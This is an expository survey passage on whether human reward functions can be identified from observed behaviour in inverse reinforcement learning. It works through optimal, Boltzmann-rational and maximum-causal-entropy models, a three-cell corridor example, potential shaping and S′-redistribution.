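# Identifiability of human preferences from observed actions in inverse reward learning

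## Inferring what a person wants from what they do

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what a person wants from what they do. The answer is a reward function, which gives each thing that can happen a number for how much the person wants it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, a programmer supplies the reward function, and an algorithm searches by trial and error for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) lists some of the people who face the inverse problem: a labour economist watching workers choose between job offers, a health researcher who wants to know how physicians trade risk against benefit, and an engineer with recordings of expert helicopter pilots.

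Different wants can lead to the same actions. Someone who cycles to work every day may like the exercise, want to save the bus fare, or both, and watching them cycle the same route for ten more years would not show which. Identifiability concerns how much observed actions can reveal in principle about what a person wants, and what it takes to determine the rest.

### States, actions and rewards

Work on IRL nearly always describes the person's situation as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of someone acting step by step in a world where the results of actions depend partly on chance. It has a set of states (the situations the person can be in) and a set of actions. The dynamics are the probabilities τ(s′ | s, a) that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the person got there.

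The reward function R(s, a, s′) assigns a number to each transition, which consists of a state s, an action a and the next state s′. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives three steps from now is worth 0.9³ = 0.729 now, and a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

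A policy π is a rule giving the action, or the probability π(a | s) of each action, in every state. Its value V^π(s) is the total discounted reward that a person starting in s can expect by following it. The Q-value Q^π(s, a) is the same expectation for someone who first takes action a, whatever the policy prescribes, and follows π from then on. Each quantity determines the other:

Q^π(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γ V^π(s′) ]

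V^π(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) Q^π(s, a)

Here E is the average over the next states s′ that the dynamics allow. The best achievable values, V∗ and Q∗, obey the same first equation, but the second takes the maximum over actions instead of the average: V∗(s) = maxₐ Q∗(s, a). An action is optimal in a state if no other action there has a higher Q∗, and a policy is optimal if it uses only optimal actions.

Many authors write the reward as R(s, a), without the next state. In a fixed environment this loses nothing, because replacing R(s, a, s′) with its average over next states leaves every value unchanged. But Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this replacement is valid only under the dynamics used to compute the average. Anyone who wants to use a reward in a different environment therefore has to keep R(s, a, s′).

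### Where the inverse problem came from

The problem is older than machine learning. In *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?* (1964), the control theorist Rudolf Kalman took a control law (an engineer's term for a policy) as given. He then looked for every performance index, a quantity to be minimized, for which that law would be the best possible.

A year later, Obermayer and Muckler (1965) applied the method to people in *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, a contractor's report for NASA. They wanted to know which criteria a human operator was optimising when trying to reduce an error shown on a display to zero. They took published equations describing how operators respond and worked backwards to the weights on the various kinds of error. They noted that, without some restriction, one can find a loss function that makes any control system optimal, even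 an unstable one. They also had too few equations to determine all the weights, so they set the weight on control effort to 1 and the weights on cross-products to zero, and solved for the rest. Some of the weights came out negative, as if the operator wanted larger errors. They suspected, among other things, that the fitted equations had left out signals to which the operators were responding. In the one case where they added such a signal, they could make the negative weight disappear.

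Economists took up the question in the 1970s. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) cites Thomas Sargent's 1978 work on wages and the changing demand for labour as an example. Economists also developed the field now called dynamic discrete choice, which estimates preferences from sequences of decisions. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) shows that this field and IRL use much the same mathematics, although they developed separately.

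In machine learning, the usual starting point is Stuart Russell's three-page abstract, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998). According to Cao and colleagues, Russell already saw that the problem is ill-posed, because even perfect information about a person's optimal behaviour does not determine the reward. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell characterised the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal and offered three algorithms for picking one. They used the term "degeneracy" for the existence of a large set of rewards that all fit the policy.

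### Three models of how wants become actions

Inferring rewards from actions requires an assumption about how rewards lead to actions. This assumption is called the behavioural model, and it is a rule for deriving a policy from a reward function. Skalse and Abate observe that a complete behavioural model would answer many of the main questions of psychology and cognitive science. In practice, IRL uses much simpler models, and most current algorithms rely on one of three.

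Under the **optimal** model, the person takes only actions with the highest Q∗. When several actions tie, any mixture of them is optimal, so one reward function can have many optimal policies. The model does not allow for mistakes, so a single mistaken action in the record rules out every reward function under which that action is worse than the best alternative.

A **Boltzmann-rational** person chooses better actions more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of their value:

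π(a | s) = exp(β Q∗(s, a)) / Σₐ′ exp(β Q∗(s, a′))

The positive number β sets how reliably the person chooses better actions. If one of two actions is better by 1 unit of Q∗, the person picks it about 73% of the time with β = 1 and about 99.3% of the time with β = 5. As β approaches zero, that probability approaches 50%. Every action has some chance of being chosen, but the lower its Q∗, the smaller that chance.

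The third model is **maximum causal entropy**. Here the person maximises reward plus a bonus for being unpredictable:

E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) + α H(π(· | sₜ)) ) ]

H is the entropy of the choice in the current state, −Σₐ π(a | s) log π(a | s). It is zero when the person always does the same thing and largest when all actions are equally likely; for two actions the maximum is log 2, about 0.69. The weight α sets the size of the bonus. The policy that maximises this total is unique and has a familiar shape,

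π(a | s) = exp(Q^soft(s, a)/α) / Σₐ′ exp(Q^soft(s, a′)/α)

but with a different Q-value inside it:

Q^soft(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γ α log Σₐ′ exp(Q^soft(s′, a′)/α) ]

The logarithm of the sum of exponentials is a softened maximum. Multiplied by α, it is at least the largest Q^soft in the next state and exceeds it by at most α times the logarithm of the number of actions. As α approaches zero, this gap shrinks to zero and the person's behavior becomes optimal.

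The two noisy models are similar but differ in how the person regards the future. The Boltzmann-rational person rates each action as if every later choice will be perfect, but still chooses noisily. In the causal entropy model, the person's ratings account for their own later randomness. Skalse and Abate give the example of a traveller choosing between a direct train and a slightly faster journey with several changes. A perfect planner takes the faster route, but someone who knows they sometimes miss connections may well prefer the direct train. The entropy bonus roughly captures this kind of caution.

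"Causal" refers to what the person knows when choosing. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the bonus counts only the randomness of each choice given what has happened so far. A bonus for the randomness of the whole course of events would also reward the person for choosing actions with uncertain results, since these make the future less predictable. They also say the model is popular because it treats poor actions as random mistakes, so some nontrivial rewards remain possible even when the record contains errors.

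Economists derive the same formula without assuming that the person randomises. They assume that each action's appeal is subject to a momentary shock, which the observer cannot see, and that the person takes whichever action is best once the shock is added. If the shocks are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, the chance that a given action is best is given by exactly the exponential formula above. Kang proves that with shocks of unit scale and zero mean, and α = 1, the two accounts give the same policy for every reward function. So no one can tell from a record of states and actions whether the person is randomising or responding to hidden shocks.

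### Why not simply copy the behaviour?

Training a machine to act as a person does may not require inferring the person's reward. Supervised learning can fit a policy directly to pairs of states and actions, without assuming that the person is maximising anything. Even methods that infer a reward need not find the right one. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) showed that its algorithm performs nearly as well as the expert, judged by the expert's own unknown reward, though it may never recover that reward.

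However, a copied policy is tied to the circumstances in which it arose. Cao and colleagues connect this to a criticism that the economist Robert Lucas made in 1976: when the rules people face change, their decision rules change too, so patterns fitted to old behaviour stop predicting what they do. Rawat and Rust describe a case from Denmark, which has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world. The tax had varied so little that past behaviour offered hardly any basis for predicting the effects of a different rate. Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues instead estimated what Danish car owners want and computed what they would do under other taxes. They calculated that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher one on petrol would leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions. These predictions depend on the estimated preferences being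 correct, not just consistent with behaviour under the old tax.

Knowing the reward can also let a learner do better than its teacher. A learner that only copies a driver will repeat the driver's wrong turns, but one that knows what the driver wanted can look for a shorter route. Sometimes the aim is to learn the motives themselves, as when biologists use IRL to understand animal behaviour or when a machine is supposed to serve a person's real preferences. Skalse and Abate sharply distinguish this use from imitation. An imitator can use a false reward if it produces the right actions, but a false reward is a failure when the aim is to learn the motives.

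### What unlimited data would settle

Identifiability concerns what an observer could learn from unlimited data. If the person visits every state again and again, the frequency of each action in each state converges to the true policy, and counting where each action leads gives the dynamics. Cao and colleagues therefore separate the statistical problem of estimating the policy from the inverse problem proper, which is to infer the reward from the policy. One can study the inverse problem as if the policy were already known.

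The feasible set contains all reward functions that would produce the observed behaviour under the assumed behavioural model. If the set has a single member, the reward is identifiable. Usually it has infinitely many, so it is useful to describe how they differ. A reward is identifiable up to a transformation if the data determine it except for changes of a stated kind. The simplest such change is adding a constant. If every reward rises by 1, with γ = 0.9, every Q-value rises by 10. A Boltzmann-rational person's choices depend only on differences between Q-values, so the policy stays the same and no observer of that policy can tell the two rewards apart.

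Estimation error, by contrast, shrinks towards zero with more observation. If someone turns right at a junction 73% of the time, an estimate from a hundred visits has a standard error of about four percentage points, and an estimate from ten thousand visits has one of less than half a point. But more observation cannot rule out any reward in a feasible set that was derived from the exact policy. Gleave and Toyer mention a third kind of ignorance, in which two rewards may recommend different actions only in states that the person never entered while being observed. The idealised question removes this kind by taking the policy as known in every state.

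The feasible set and the reward's identifiability both depend on the behavioural model, the dynamics and discount factor that the observer takes as known, and the reward functions allowed as candidates.

### A corridor with three cells

A very small world can illustrate most of this. Three cells, A, B and C, lie in a row from left to right, with a wall at each end. A person in the corridor has two actions, left and right. Each action always has the same result from a given cell, and a person who walks into a wall stays in the same cell.

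| Cell | Left leads to | Right leads to |
|---|---|---|
| A | A (wall) | B |
| B | A | C |
| C | B | C (wall) |

The discount factor is 0.9. Each action in each cell has only one possible result, so a reward function is a list of six numbers, one for each action in each cell. If the reward depends only on the cell, three numbers are enough, R(A), R(B) and R(C), and the person receives the reward for the cell they are in when they act.

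The person always goes right, from A to B, then from B to C, and then into the wall at C on every later step. The observer has seen this from every starting cell as often as they like, and knows the layout and the discount factor but not the six numbers. Both noisy models give every action a nonzero probability, so of the three models only the optimal one can produce exactly this behaviour.

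## The rewards that fit one optimal policy

Suppose the person in the corridor always goes right because no other behaviour would serve them better. Their reward function must then make going right at least as good as going left in every cell. For rewards that depend only on the state, Ng and Russell wrote this requirement as a list of linear inequalities in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Amin and Singh call the result a fundamental theorem for IRL in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016).

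### From a policy to a list of inequalities

Take a policy π with a single action π(s) in each state, and let the person receive R(s) for the state they are in when they act. The value of each state is then

V^π(s) = R(s) + γ Σₛ′ τ(s′ | s, π(s)) V^π(s′)

With n states, these are n linear equations in n unknown values. Solving them gives each value as a weighted sum of the rewards, where each state's reward is weighted by the expected discounted number of times the person visits that state.

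The policy is optimal exactly when no change of a single action improves on it, so that Q^π(s, π(s)) ≥ Q^π(s, a) for every state s and action a. Single changes are enough because, if none of them helps, V^π satisfies the equation V(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a), and V∗ is the only solution of that equation. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, takes the next step by writing out both sides. The reward R(s) appears on each side, since the person receives it whatever they do, and it cancels. So does γ. The remaining condition is

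Σₛ′ τ(s′ | s, π(s)) V^π(s′) ≥ Σₛ′ τ(s′ | s, a) V^π(s′)

The observed action must lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those any alternative leads to. In matrix form, with P_a for the table of transition probabilities under action a, P_π for the table under the policy and I for the identity matrix, this becomes

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ R ≥ 0 for every action a

The observer knows everything to the left of R. With n states and k actions there are n(k − 1) inequalities to check.

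### The corridor's feasible set

In the corridor, let the reward depend only on the cell, and write R_A, R_B and R_C for the three unknown numbers. A person who always goes right stays in C forever once they get there, so

V(C) = R_C / (1 − 0.9) = 10R_C

V(B) = R_B + 0.9 × 10R_C = R_B + 9R_C

V(A) = R_A + 0.9(R_B + 9R_C) = R_A + 0.9R_B + 8.1R_C

Each cell contributes one inequality.

| Cell | Right leads to | Left leads to | Requirement | In terms of rewards |
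|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | A | V(B) ≥ V(A) | R_A ≤ 0.9R_C + 0.1R_B |
| B | C | A | V(C) ≥ V(A) | R_A + 0.9R_B ≤ 1.9R_C |
| C | C | B | V(C) ≥ V(B) | R_B ≤ R_C |

The requirement at B is redundant because V(C) ≥ V(B) and V(B) ≥ V(A) imply it. The feasible set is therefore all rewards with R_B ≤ R_C and R_A ≤ 0.9R_C + 0.1R_B.

The weights 0.9 and 0.1 are the shares of the person's discounted future spent in C and B after leaving A. That future has a total weight of 10, with 1 for the single step in B and 9 for the stay in C. Leaving A is worthwhile if the weighted average of the rewards in C and B is at least the reward in A. Together, the two inequalities imply that the reward in C is at least as high as in A or B, but they do not determine whether the person prefers A to B.

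If two rewards fit the same optimal policy, so does their sum, and so does any positive multiple of either. A reward that fits still fits after adding the same constant to every cell. Amin and Singh also cap how large or small each reward may be, which makes the feasible set a convex polytope, a solid with flat sides and no dents.

In *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Komanduru and Honorio (2019) treat each inequality as a vector. For the corridor, the vectors are (−1, 0.1, 0.9), (−1, −0.9, 1.9) and (0, −1, 1). A reward is also a vector, and it fits if none of these three lies on the opposite side of the plane through the origin perpendicular to it. Some planes have all three vectors strictly on one side. Such a plane can tilt slightly in any direction without touching a vector, so infinitely many rewards fit, even if rewards that differ only in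 scale are counted as one.

Other policies are optimal for far fewer rewards. If the person goes right in A, left in B and right in C, they move back and forth between A and B when they start in either cell, and stay in C when they start there. Optimality now requires V(B) ≥ V(A), V(A) ≥ V(C) and V(C) ≥ V(B). All three values must therefore be equal, which happens only if all three cells have the same reward. Of the eight policies with one action per cell, only this one and its mirror image rule out every non-constant reward. In Komanduru and Honorio's classification, this is a case where some non-zero reward fits but none makes every observed action strictly better than its alternatives. Constant rewards fit any policy because the entries of each vector add up to zero, so another case in their classification, in which only the zero reward fits, can never arise.

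### Four people who always go right

The following four rewards, written (R_A, R_B, R_C), all satisfy the inequalities for "always right". The last two columns give each person's best behaviour after a change to the corridor. In one, a builder puts a wall between B and C. In the other, the floor in B becomes sticky, so each attempt to go right from there succeeds only half the time, while going left always works.

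| Reward | V(A), V(B), V(C) before the change | Wall between B and C | Sticky floor in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1): wants C | 8.1, 9, 10 | Cannot reach C from A or B, and does not care which of the two to be in | Still heads for C |
| (−1, 0, 0): flees A | −1, 0, 0 | Goes to B and stays there | Leaves A and never returns |
| (0, −5, 1): dislikes B but crosses it | 3.6, 4, 10 | Goes to A and stays there | Stays in A if already there; from B, carries on to C |
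| (0, 0, 0): indifferent | 0, 0, 0 | Anything | Anything |

The person who dislikes B crosses it because the reward in C outweighs the penalty in B. Seen from A, passing through B subtracts 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 and staying in C adds 8.1. With R_A = 0 and R_C = 1, going right remains optimal until R_B falls below −9. The sticky floor changes the best action in A because crossing B then takes two steps on average. This lowers the value of being in B from 4 to about −0.9, so someone in A does better to stay there for a value of 0.

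With the wall in place, this person and the one fleeing A head in opposite directions. A machine that had only copied "always right" would walk the person who dislikes B from A into B and keep them there, for a total value of −45 instead of 0. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement* (2025) mentions this risk of using a copied policy in a new environment.

Amin and Singh treat adding a constant to a reward, or multiplying it by a positive number, as a change of units, like counting in cents instead of dollars. They remove these differences by rescaling every non-constant reward to run from 0 to 1. The first three rewards become (0, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (5/6, 0, 1), while the constant one stays at (0, 0, 0). All four are still different after rescaling, so they represent different preferences.

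### Why the zero reward always fits

If the reward is zero in every state, every value is zero and each inequality reduces to 0 ≥ 0, which holds for any policy in any environment. The zero reward therefore fits a person who always goes left as well as one who wanders about, so it can't be used to predict what either will do.

Amin and Singh show that no algorithm can recognise every indifferent person and also find the true reward of everyone else. An indifferent person may do anything, including going right in every cell forever. The person who wants C produces the same record, so an algorithm that always identifies indifferent people must return "indifferent" for both, and is wrong about the one who wants C. Observing more environments does not help, since the indifferent person could act the same way as the other in all of them. Amin and Singh therefore define success so that an algorithm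 may give any answer when the true reward is constant, but must find every other reward up to an added constant and a positive scale factor.

An observer who assumes that the person wants something can discard the zero reward. That assumption comes from outside the data, and it does not help determine whether the person wants C or is fleeing A.

### Ties, and seeing every optimal action

Under the zero reward, all actions are tied. Some actions are also tied for the person fleeing A. Once they are in C, staying there and stepping back to B are equally good, so going right is only one of the things they might do. When an inequality holds with equality, the person is indifferent between the actions it compares.

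Amin and Singh give an example on a larger map, where an agent takes a shortest path to a cell x from wherever it starts. Perhaps only x is rewarding, and the agent chooses arbitrarily among equally short paths. Or perhaps another cell, y, also carries a smaller reward, and the agent deliberately passes through y whenever a shortest path to x allows it.

Observers can learn more if they know that the person takes each optimal action at least some of the time. If such a person never goes left in C, going left must be strictly worse there. Both corridor inequalities for "always right" then become strict, R_B < R_C and R_A < 0.9R_C + 0.1R_B, which eliminates (−1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0). The gain is limited, because (−1, 0, 0.001) still fits, and a person with those rewards also cares almost exclusively about getting away from A.

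Seeing a tie can be far more informative. If the person always goes right in A and B but takes both actions in C, then R_B = R_C and R_A is lower. Every such reward is (−1, 0, 0) multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. So among rewards that depend only on the cell, only one fits, up to a change of units.

Skalse and Abate work out what happens without the restriction to state-only rewards. They prove that observing every optimal action determines the reward up to what they call an optimality-preserving transformation. To construct one, choose any number ψ(s) as the new value of each state. Then set the expected rewards so that

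E[ R(s, a, s′) + γψ(s′) ] ≤ ψ(s)

with equality for the actions that were optimal before, and only for those.

In the corridor there are now six rewards, one for each action in each cell. The reward for going right must equal the chosen value of the cell minus 0.9 times the chosen value of the next cell. Since the three values are free, the three rewards for going right can be any numbers. The rewards for going left each have an upper limit but no lower one. We can no longer conclude even that C has the highest reward, because the person may just like walking right. A reward of 1 for every step right and 0 for every step left, including steps into the wall, fits the observed actions. Cao and colleagues mention constructions of this kind, which reward only the observed action. If the reward for that action is the same in every state, the construction works for any policy that takes a single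 action in each state.

Skalse and Abate also show that if the person may leave out some optimal actions, the record does not determine even which policies are optimal. Suppose the true reward is (0, 0, 1) and the observer settles on (−1, 0, 0). A machine that maximises the inferred reward could move back and forth between C and B. Starting from C, this earns about 5.3 in true reward, whereas staying at C would earn 10.

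### The ranking of imperfect policies

A reward function ranks all policies by expected total reward, including those that aren't optimal. Anyone choosing between two flawed plans needs that ranking, but optimal behaviour rarely reveals it.

"Always right" is the only optimal policy for both the person who wants C and the person who dislikes B but crosses it, yet the two can rank worse policies in opposite orders. Suppose each starts in A and can either stay there forever or walk right to C and then pace between C and B. Staying is worth 0 to both. Pacing is worth about 4.3 to the person who wants C, but about −19.4 to the person who dislikes B, who has to enter B at every other step.

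According to Skalse and Abate's general result, for any dynamics and any discount factor, there are reward functions that have the same optimal policies but rank policies differently, unless the environment has exactly one state and two actions. In that case, a policy is just the probability of choosing the better action, and a higher probability is always better (if the actions tie, all policies are equally good). With a third action, knowing which action is best does not tell the observer how to order the other two. With a second state, optimal behaviour shows which action is better in each state, but not whether a mistake in one state loses more reward than a mistake in the other. A noisy chooser reveals more, since the frequency of their mistakes depends on how much reward the mistakes lose.

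In larger problems, some records still determine the ranking of policies. If there is one state with three actions, and a person uses two of them but never the third, then a policy's value depends only on how likely it is to choose the third. If every action is optimal in every state, all policies are worth the same. Skalse and Abate consider these cases marginal. They do not compute how far apart two rewards with the same optimal policies can be, but they expect the distance to be large in most environments.

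### Would watching for longer help?

Years of further observation would not separate the four people. Suppose an observer starts out thinking that (0, 0, 1) and (0, −5, 1) are equally likely. Under either reward, the person moves right with certainty in every cell. Each new step to the right multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, so the odds are still even after a million steps.

A long record can count against the rewards with ties, but only under an extra assumption about how the person breaks them. If the person fleeing A tossed a fair coin whenever two actions were equally good, ten steps right in a row from C would have a probability of 1 in 1,024. A long record of such steps would make that reward implausible, along with the zero reward. But someone who breaks ties by habit could go right every time, so a longer record would not count against these rewards.

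More observations help when they cover new states. Suppose the observer has seen the person only in C, where they stay. The reward (2, −10, 1) explains this, because the person would rather be in A but would have to cross B to get there, and the trip is worth 8.2 while staying is worth 10. Under this reward, a person who started in A would stay there, so seeing them leave A once would rule it out, which another thousand observations from C could not do. Such gaps in coverage matter for recent work that tries to estimate the entire feasible set from a fixed dataset. The usual definition of that set requires the person's policy to be optimal in every state, which, according to *Offline Inverse RL*, is an unrealistic target unless the data cover the full space.

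Amin and Singh's simulations show how much of the reward can remain unknown even when the coverage is complete. They placed an agent on a 10 × 10 grid in which one cell had a reward of 10, five cells had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. The learner saw the agent's full policy in a single maze and had to estimate the reward of every cell. The simulations covered 1,300 variants, which differed in the maze and in a setting of the rule for choosing one reward among those that fit the policy. Even the best variant had an error of more than 5 on its worst cell. Part of that error may be due to the rule, which selected one reward from a large feasible set. But guessing 5 for every cell, without watching the agent, would have given a maximum error of exactly 5.

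## What noisy choices reveal and leave open

The four people who always go right look alike because none of them makes mistakes. Suppose instead that each is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, and that the observer knows this. Going right is still at least as good as going left in every cell, but they now sometimes go left, and do so less often where the loss from it is larger. The table shows how often each person goes right.

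| Reward (R_A, R_B, R_C) | In A | In B | In C |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1): wants C | 69% | 85% | 71% |
| (−1, 0, 0): flees A | 71% | 71% | 50% |
| (0, −5, 1): dislikes B but crosses it | 59% | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| (0, 0, 0): indifferent | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The person who wants C steps back out of it in 29% of choices, because they lose only 0.9 in reward by doing so. The person who dislikes B would have to cross it again and lose 5.4, so they step back less than once in 200 choices. A hundred visits to C are plenty to tell these two people apart, whereas a million steps without mistakes would not be enough. The zero reward fits any optimal policy, but when choices are noisy it fits only someone who goes left as often as right.

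### Errors as a measurement

Dividing the Boltzmann formula for one action by the formula for another cancels the denominators. Taking logarithms then gives

log( π(a | s) / π(b | s) ) = β ( Q∗(s, a) − Q∗(s, b) )

The left side is the log-odds of choosing a over b. Someone who goes right 80% of the time has odds of 4 to 1, and log 4 is about 1.386, so with β = 1 going right is better by 1.386 units. Noisy choices therefore give the observer an equation for the difference, whereas a perfect optimiser's choice would give only the inequality that the difference is not negative.

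Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, make the same point about people who judge which of two recorded behaviours is better. A judge who never errs reveals only which one is better, while a judge with Boltzmann noise also reveals by how much, so the noisy judgements leave less of the reward undetermined. They warn that this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. Someone who chooses wrongly 10% of the time, whatever is at stake, reveals no more than a perfect optimiser does.

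Inferring the size of a preference from noisy choices also requires a great deal of data. If one action is better than another by 10 units and β = 1, the person errs about once in 22,000 choices. An observer who records a thousand choices would probably see no errors and could conclude only that the difference is large.

### One reward for every value function

Error rates give differences between Q-values, and a Q-value combines the reward for the current step with the value of everything after it. Cao and colleagues worked out exactly which rewards remain possible under the maximum causal entropy model. They write λ for the weight on the entropy bonus (α in the formulas above) and let the reward depend on the state and the action.

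Take any policy π that gives every action some chance, and any function v that assigns a number to each state. Cao and colleagues prove that exactly one reward function has π as its policy and v as its value function:

R(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) − γ E[ v(s′) ] + v(s)

"Value" here includes the entropy bonuses still to come, so the value of a state is V(s) = λ log Σₐ exp(Q^soft(s, a)/λ).

No other reward will do, for the following reason. The denominator in the formula for the policy is exp(V(s)/λ), which means that

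λ log π(a | s) = Q^soft(s, a) − V(s)

Since Q^soft(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)], rearranging gives the formula above with V in place of v. Every reward that produces π therefore has this form, with its own value function as v.

It remains to check that the formula works for any v one cares to choose. Let V be the true value function of the reward it defines, and let g(s) = (V(s) − v(s))/λ be the discrepancy. Substituting the formula into the definition of V gives

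exp(g(s)) = Σₐ π(a | s) exp( γ E[g(s′)] )

The right side is a weighted average. In the state where g is smallest, no expected g(s′) can be below min g, so min g ≥ γ min g. Because γ is less than 1, min g cannot be negative. Similarly, in the state where g is largest, max g ≤ γ max g, so max g cannot be positive. So g is zero everywhere and V = v. The person's log-probabilities are then (R(s, a) + γ E[v(s′)] − v(s))/λ, which equals log π(a | s), as required.

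Counting unknowns leads to the same conclusion. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find. The probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves n unknowns free, one for each state. The corridor has six rewards and the policy supplies three independent numbers, so three unknowns remain free.

Economists knew of this ambiguity long before. Kang credits Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar with establishing it for dynamic discrete choice in 2002.

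### Four to one in every cell

Suppose the person in the corridor goes right 80% of the time in each cell, with λ = 1. The simplest choice, v = 0, gives a reward of log 0.8 ≈ −0.223 for going right and log 0.2 ≈ −1.609 for going left in every cell. Setting v(C) = 10 and v(A) = v(B) = 0 gives very different rewards.

| Cell and action | Leads to | Reward with v = 0 | Reward with v(C) = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
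| A, right | B | −0.223 | −0.223 |
| A, left | A | −1.609 | −1.609 |
| B, right | C | −0.223 | −9.223 |
| B, left | A | −1.609 | −1.609 |
| C, right | C | −0.223 | 0.777 |
| C, left | B | −1.609 | 8.391 |

With v = 0, the person simply likes walking right. The average reward per step is −0.50 and the entropy bonus is 0.50, so every cell has a value of zero and the future never affects a choice.

With v(C) = 10, the person values being in C but dislikes stepping into it from B. The step has a reward of −9.223, and being in C is worth 10, or 9 after discounting. The total is −0.223 for going right and −1.609 for going left, both as before. In C, the immediate reward is far higher for leaving than for staying, but staying adds a discounted future value of 9, so the totals are 9.777 for staying (right) and 8.391 for leaving (left). The difference is again 1.386, so the person still goes right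 four times out of five.

If the observer could ask both people whether they enjoy stepping right or left more in B, the person who likes walking right would say right, by 1.4 units, and the person who values C would say left, by 7.6 units. Their behaviour in this corridor does not reveal this disagreement.

### Enjoying the step or wanting what follows

If a student goes to most lectures but skips a few, an observer can estimate from the absences how strongly enjoyment and the wish for a degree together favour going, but not how much each contributes. Cao and colleagues regard this as the basic difficulty of IRL, because choices depend on immediate and future rewards together and the observer can see neither directly.

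They also ran a numerical test with 10 states, 5 actions, a discount factor of 0.95, and randomly generated rewards and dynamics. Their algorithm received the exact policy and dynamics, and searched for a reward and a value function that would reproduce the policy. From six random starting points, it found rewards whose policies closely matched the true one, with differences on the order of one in ten thousand in the example they plot, but the rewards themselves were wrong. Sampling error could not be the cause, because the algorithm had the exact policy. The policy contained only 40 independent numbers, too few to determine 50 rewards.

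An algorithm that chooses the reward that makes the observed choices most probable has the same problem. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) describes this probability as flat along a whole family of rewards, so the algorithm needs an extra rule to pick one of them. Sometimes people use such a rule without noticing. Cao and colleagues point out that many maximum entropy methods in effect treat the value function as constant, and so tacitly assume that the person is myopic. In the corridor, such a method would return the column for v = 0, in which the person likes walking right, even if the person values C.

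A deadline can separate the two considerations. On the last step before it, the person has no future to consider, so their log-odds reflect only immediate rewards. One step earlier, the log-odds also reflect how much better it is to reach the deadline in one cell than in another. Someone who watches the last two steps from every cell of the corridor can subtract the last step's log-odds from those one step earlier and recover all six rewards, up to an added constant. Cao and colleagues give general conditions under which this works, extending a 2021 result by Kuno Kim and colleagues. The observer has to know what the person receives at the end, and the rewards must not change as the deadline approaches. If the rewards may change, the choices again fit many different sets of rewards. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) restates the formula for this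 case, with a free value for each state at each time before the end.

Restricting the candidate rewards can help too. If the reward depends only on the cell, it is the same for both actions and cancels, so each choice compares only the cells the actions lead to. The person chooses between B and A when in A, between C and A when in B, and between C and B when in C. These comparisons determine all the differences in value between cells, and therefore the reward, up to a constant. Under an optimal policy, the same restriction still left infinitely many different preferences possible. For deterministic environments, Cao and colleagues prove that the restriction is enough to identify the reward up to a constant exactly when chains of such comparisons connect all the states.

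Sometimes no reward of the restricted kind fits the observed choices. In the corridor, the advantage of C over A must equal the advantage of C over B plus that of B over A, so the log-odds in B must equal the sum of those in A and C. All four rows of the table of Boltzmann-rational people meet this condition. Someone who goes right 80% of the time in every cell does not, because 80% in A and C would require about 94% in B. Such a person either cares about more than which cell they are in or does not follow the model.

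### Potential shaping

The two columns of rewards for the 80% walker differ by a change called potential shaping. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced it in 1999. Choose any function Φ of states, called a potential, and add to the reward of every transition

γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Shaping with Φ(C) = −10 and Φ = 0 elsewhere turns the column for v = 0 into the column for v(C) = 10. It changes the reward for moving from B to C by 0.9 × (−10) − 0 = −9, for staying in C by −9 + 10 = 1, and for moving from C back to B by 0 + 10 = 10.

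These changes work like a refundable deposit that earns interest. They subtract 9 from the person's reward for entering C, add 1 for each step spent there, and add 10 for leaving. For someone with a discount factor of 0.9, the later gains exactly offset the initial loss, so the changes give no reason to enter C, avoid it, stay or leave.

The same cancellation happens along any path. With discounting, the additions at successive steps are γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), then γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and so on. Each positive term cancels the negative term in the next step, leaving only −Φ(s₀), so the total changes by an amount that depends only on where the person started. This holds for any dynamics, as long as the shaping uses the person's discount factor.

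Adding a constant to every reward is a special case of potential shaping. With γ = 0.9, a potential of −10 in every state adds −9 + 10 = 1 to the reward at every step.

### S′-redistribution

When the reward also depends on the next state, a further ambiguity appears. Skalse and colleagues named it S′-redistribution: any change to the rewards of individual transitions that keeps the expected reward of every state and action the same,

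E[ R₁(s, a, s′) ] = E[ R₂(s, a, s′) ]

In the corridor with the sticky floor, half of all attempts to go right from B fail. One person gets a reward of 4 for reaching C and 0 for remaining stuck. Another gets −6 for reaching C and 10 for remaining stuck, perhaps because they enjoy the struggle. Both have an expected reward of 2 from the attempt. They must choose before they know whether it will succeed, so only the expected reward can affect their choice, and they behave identically.

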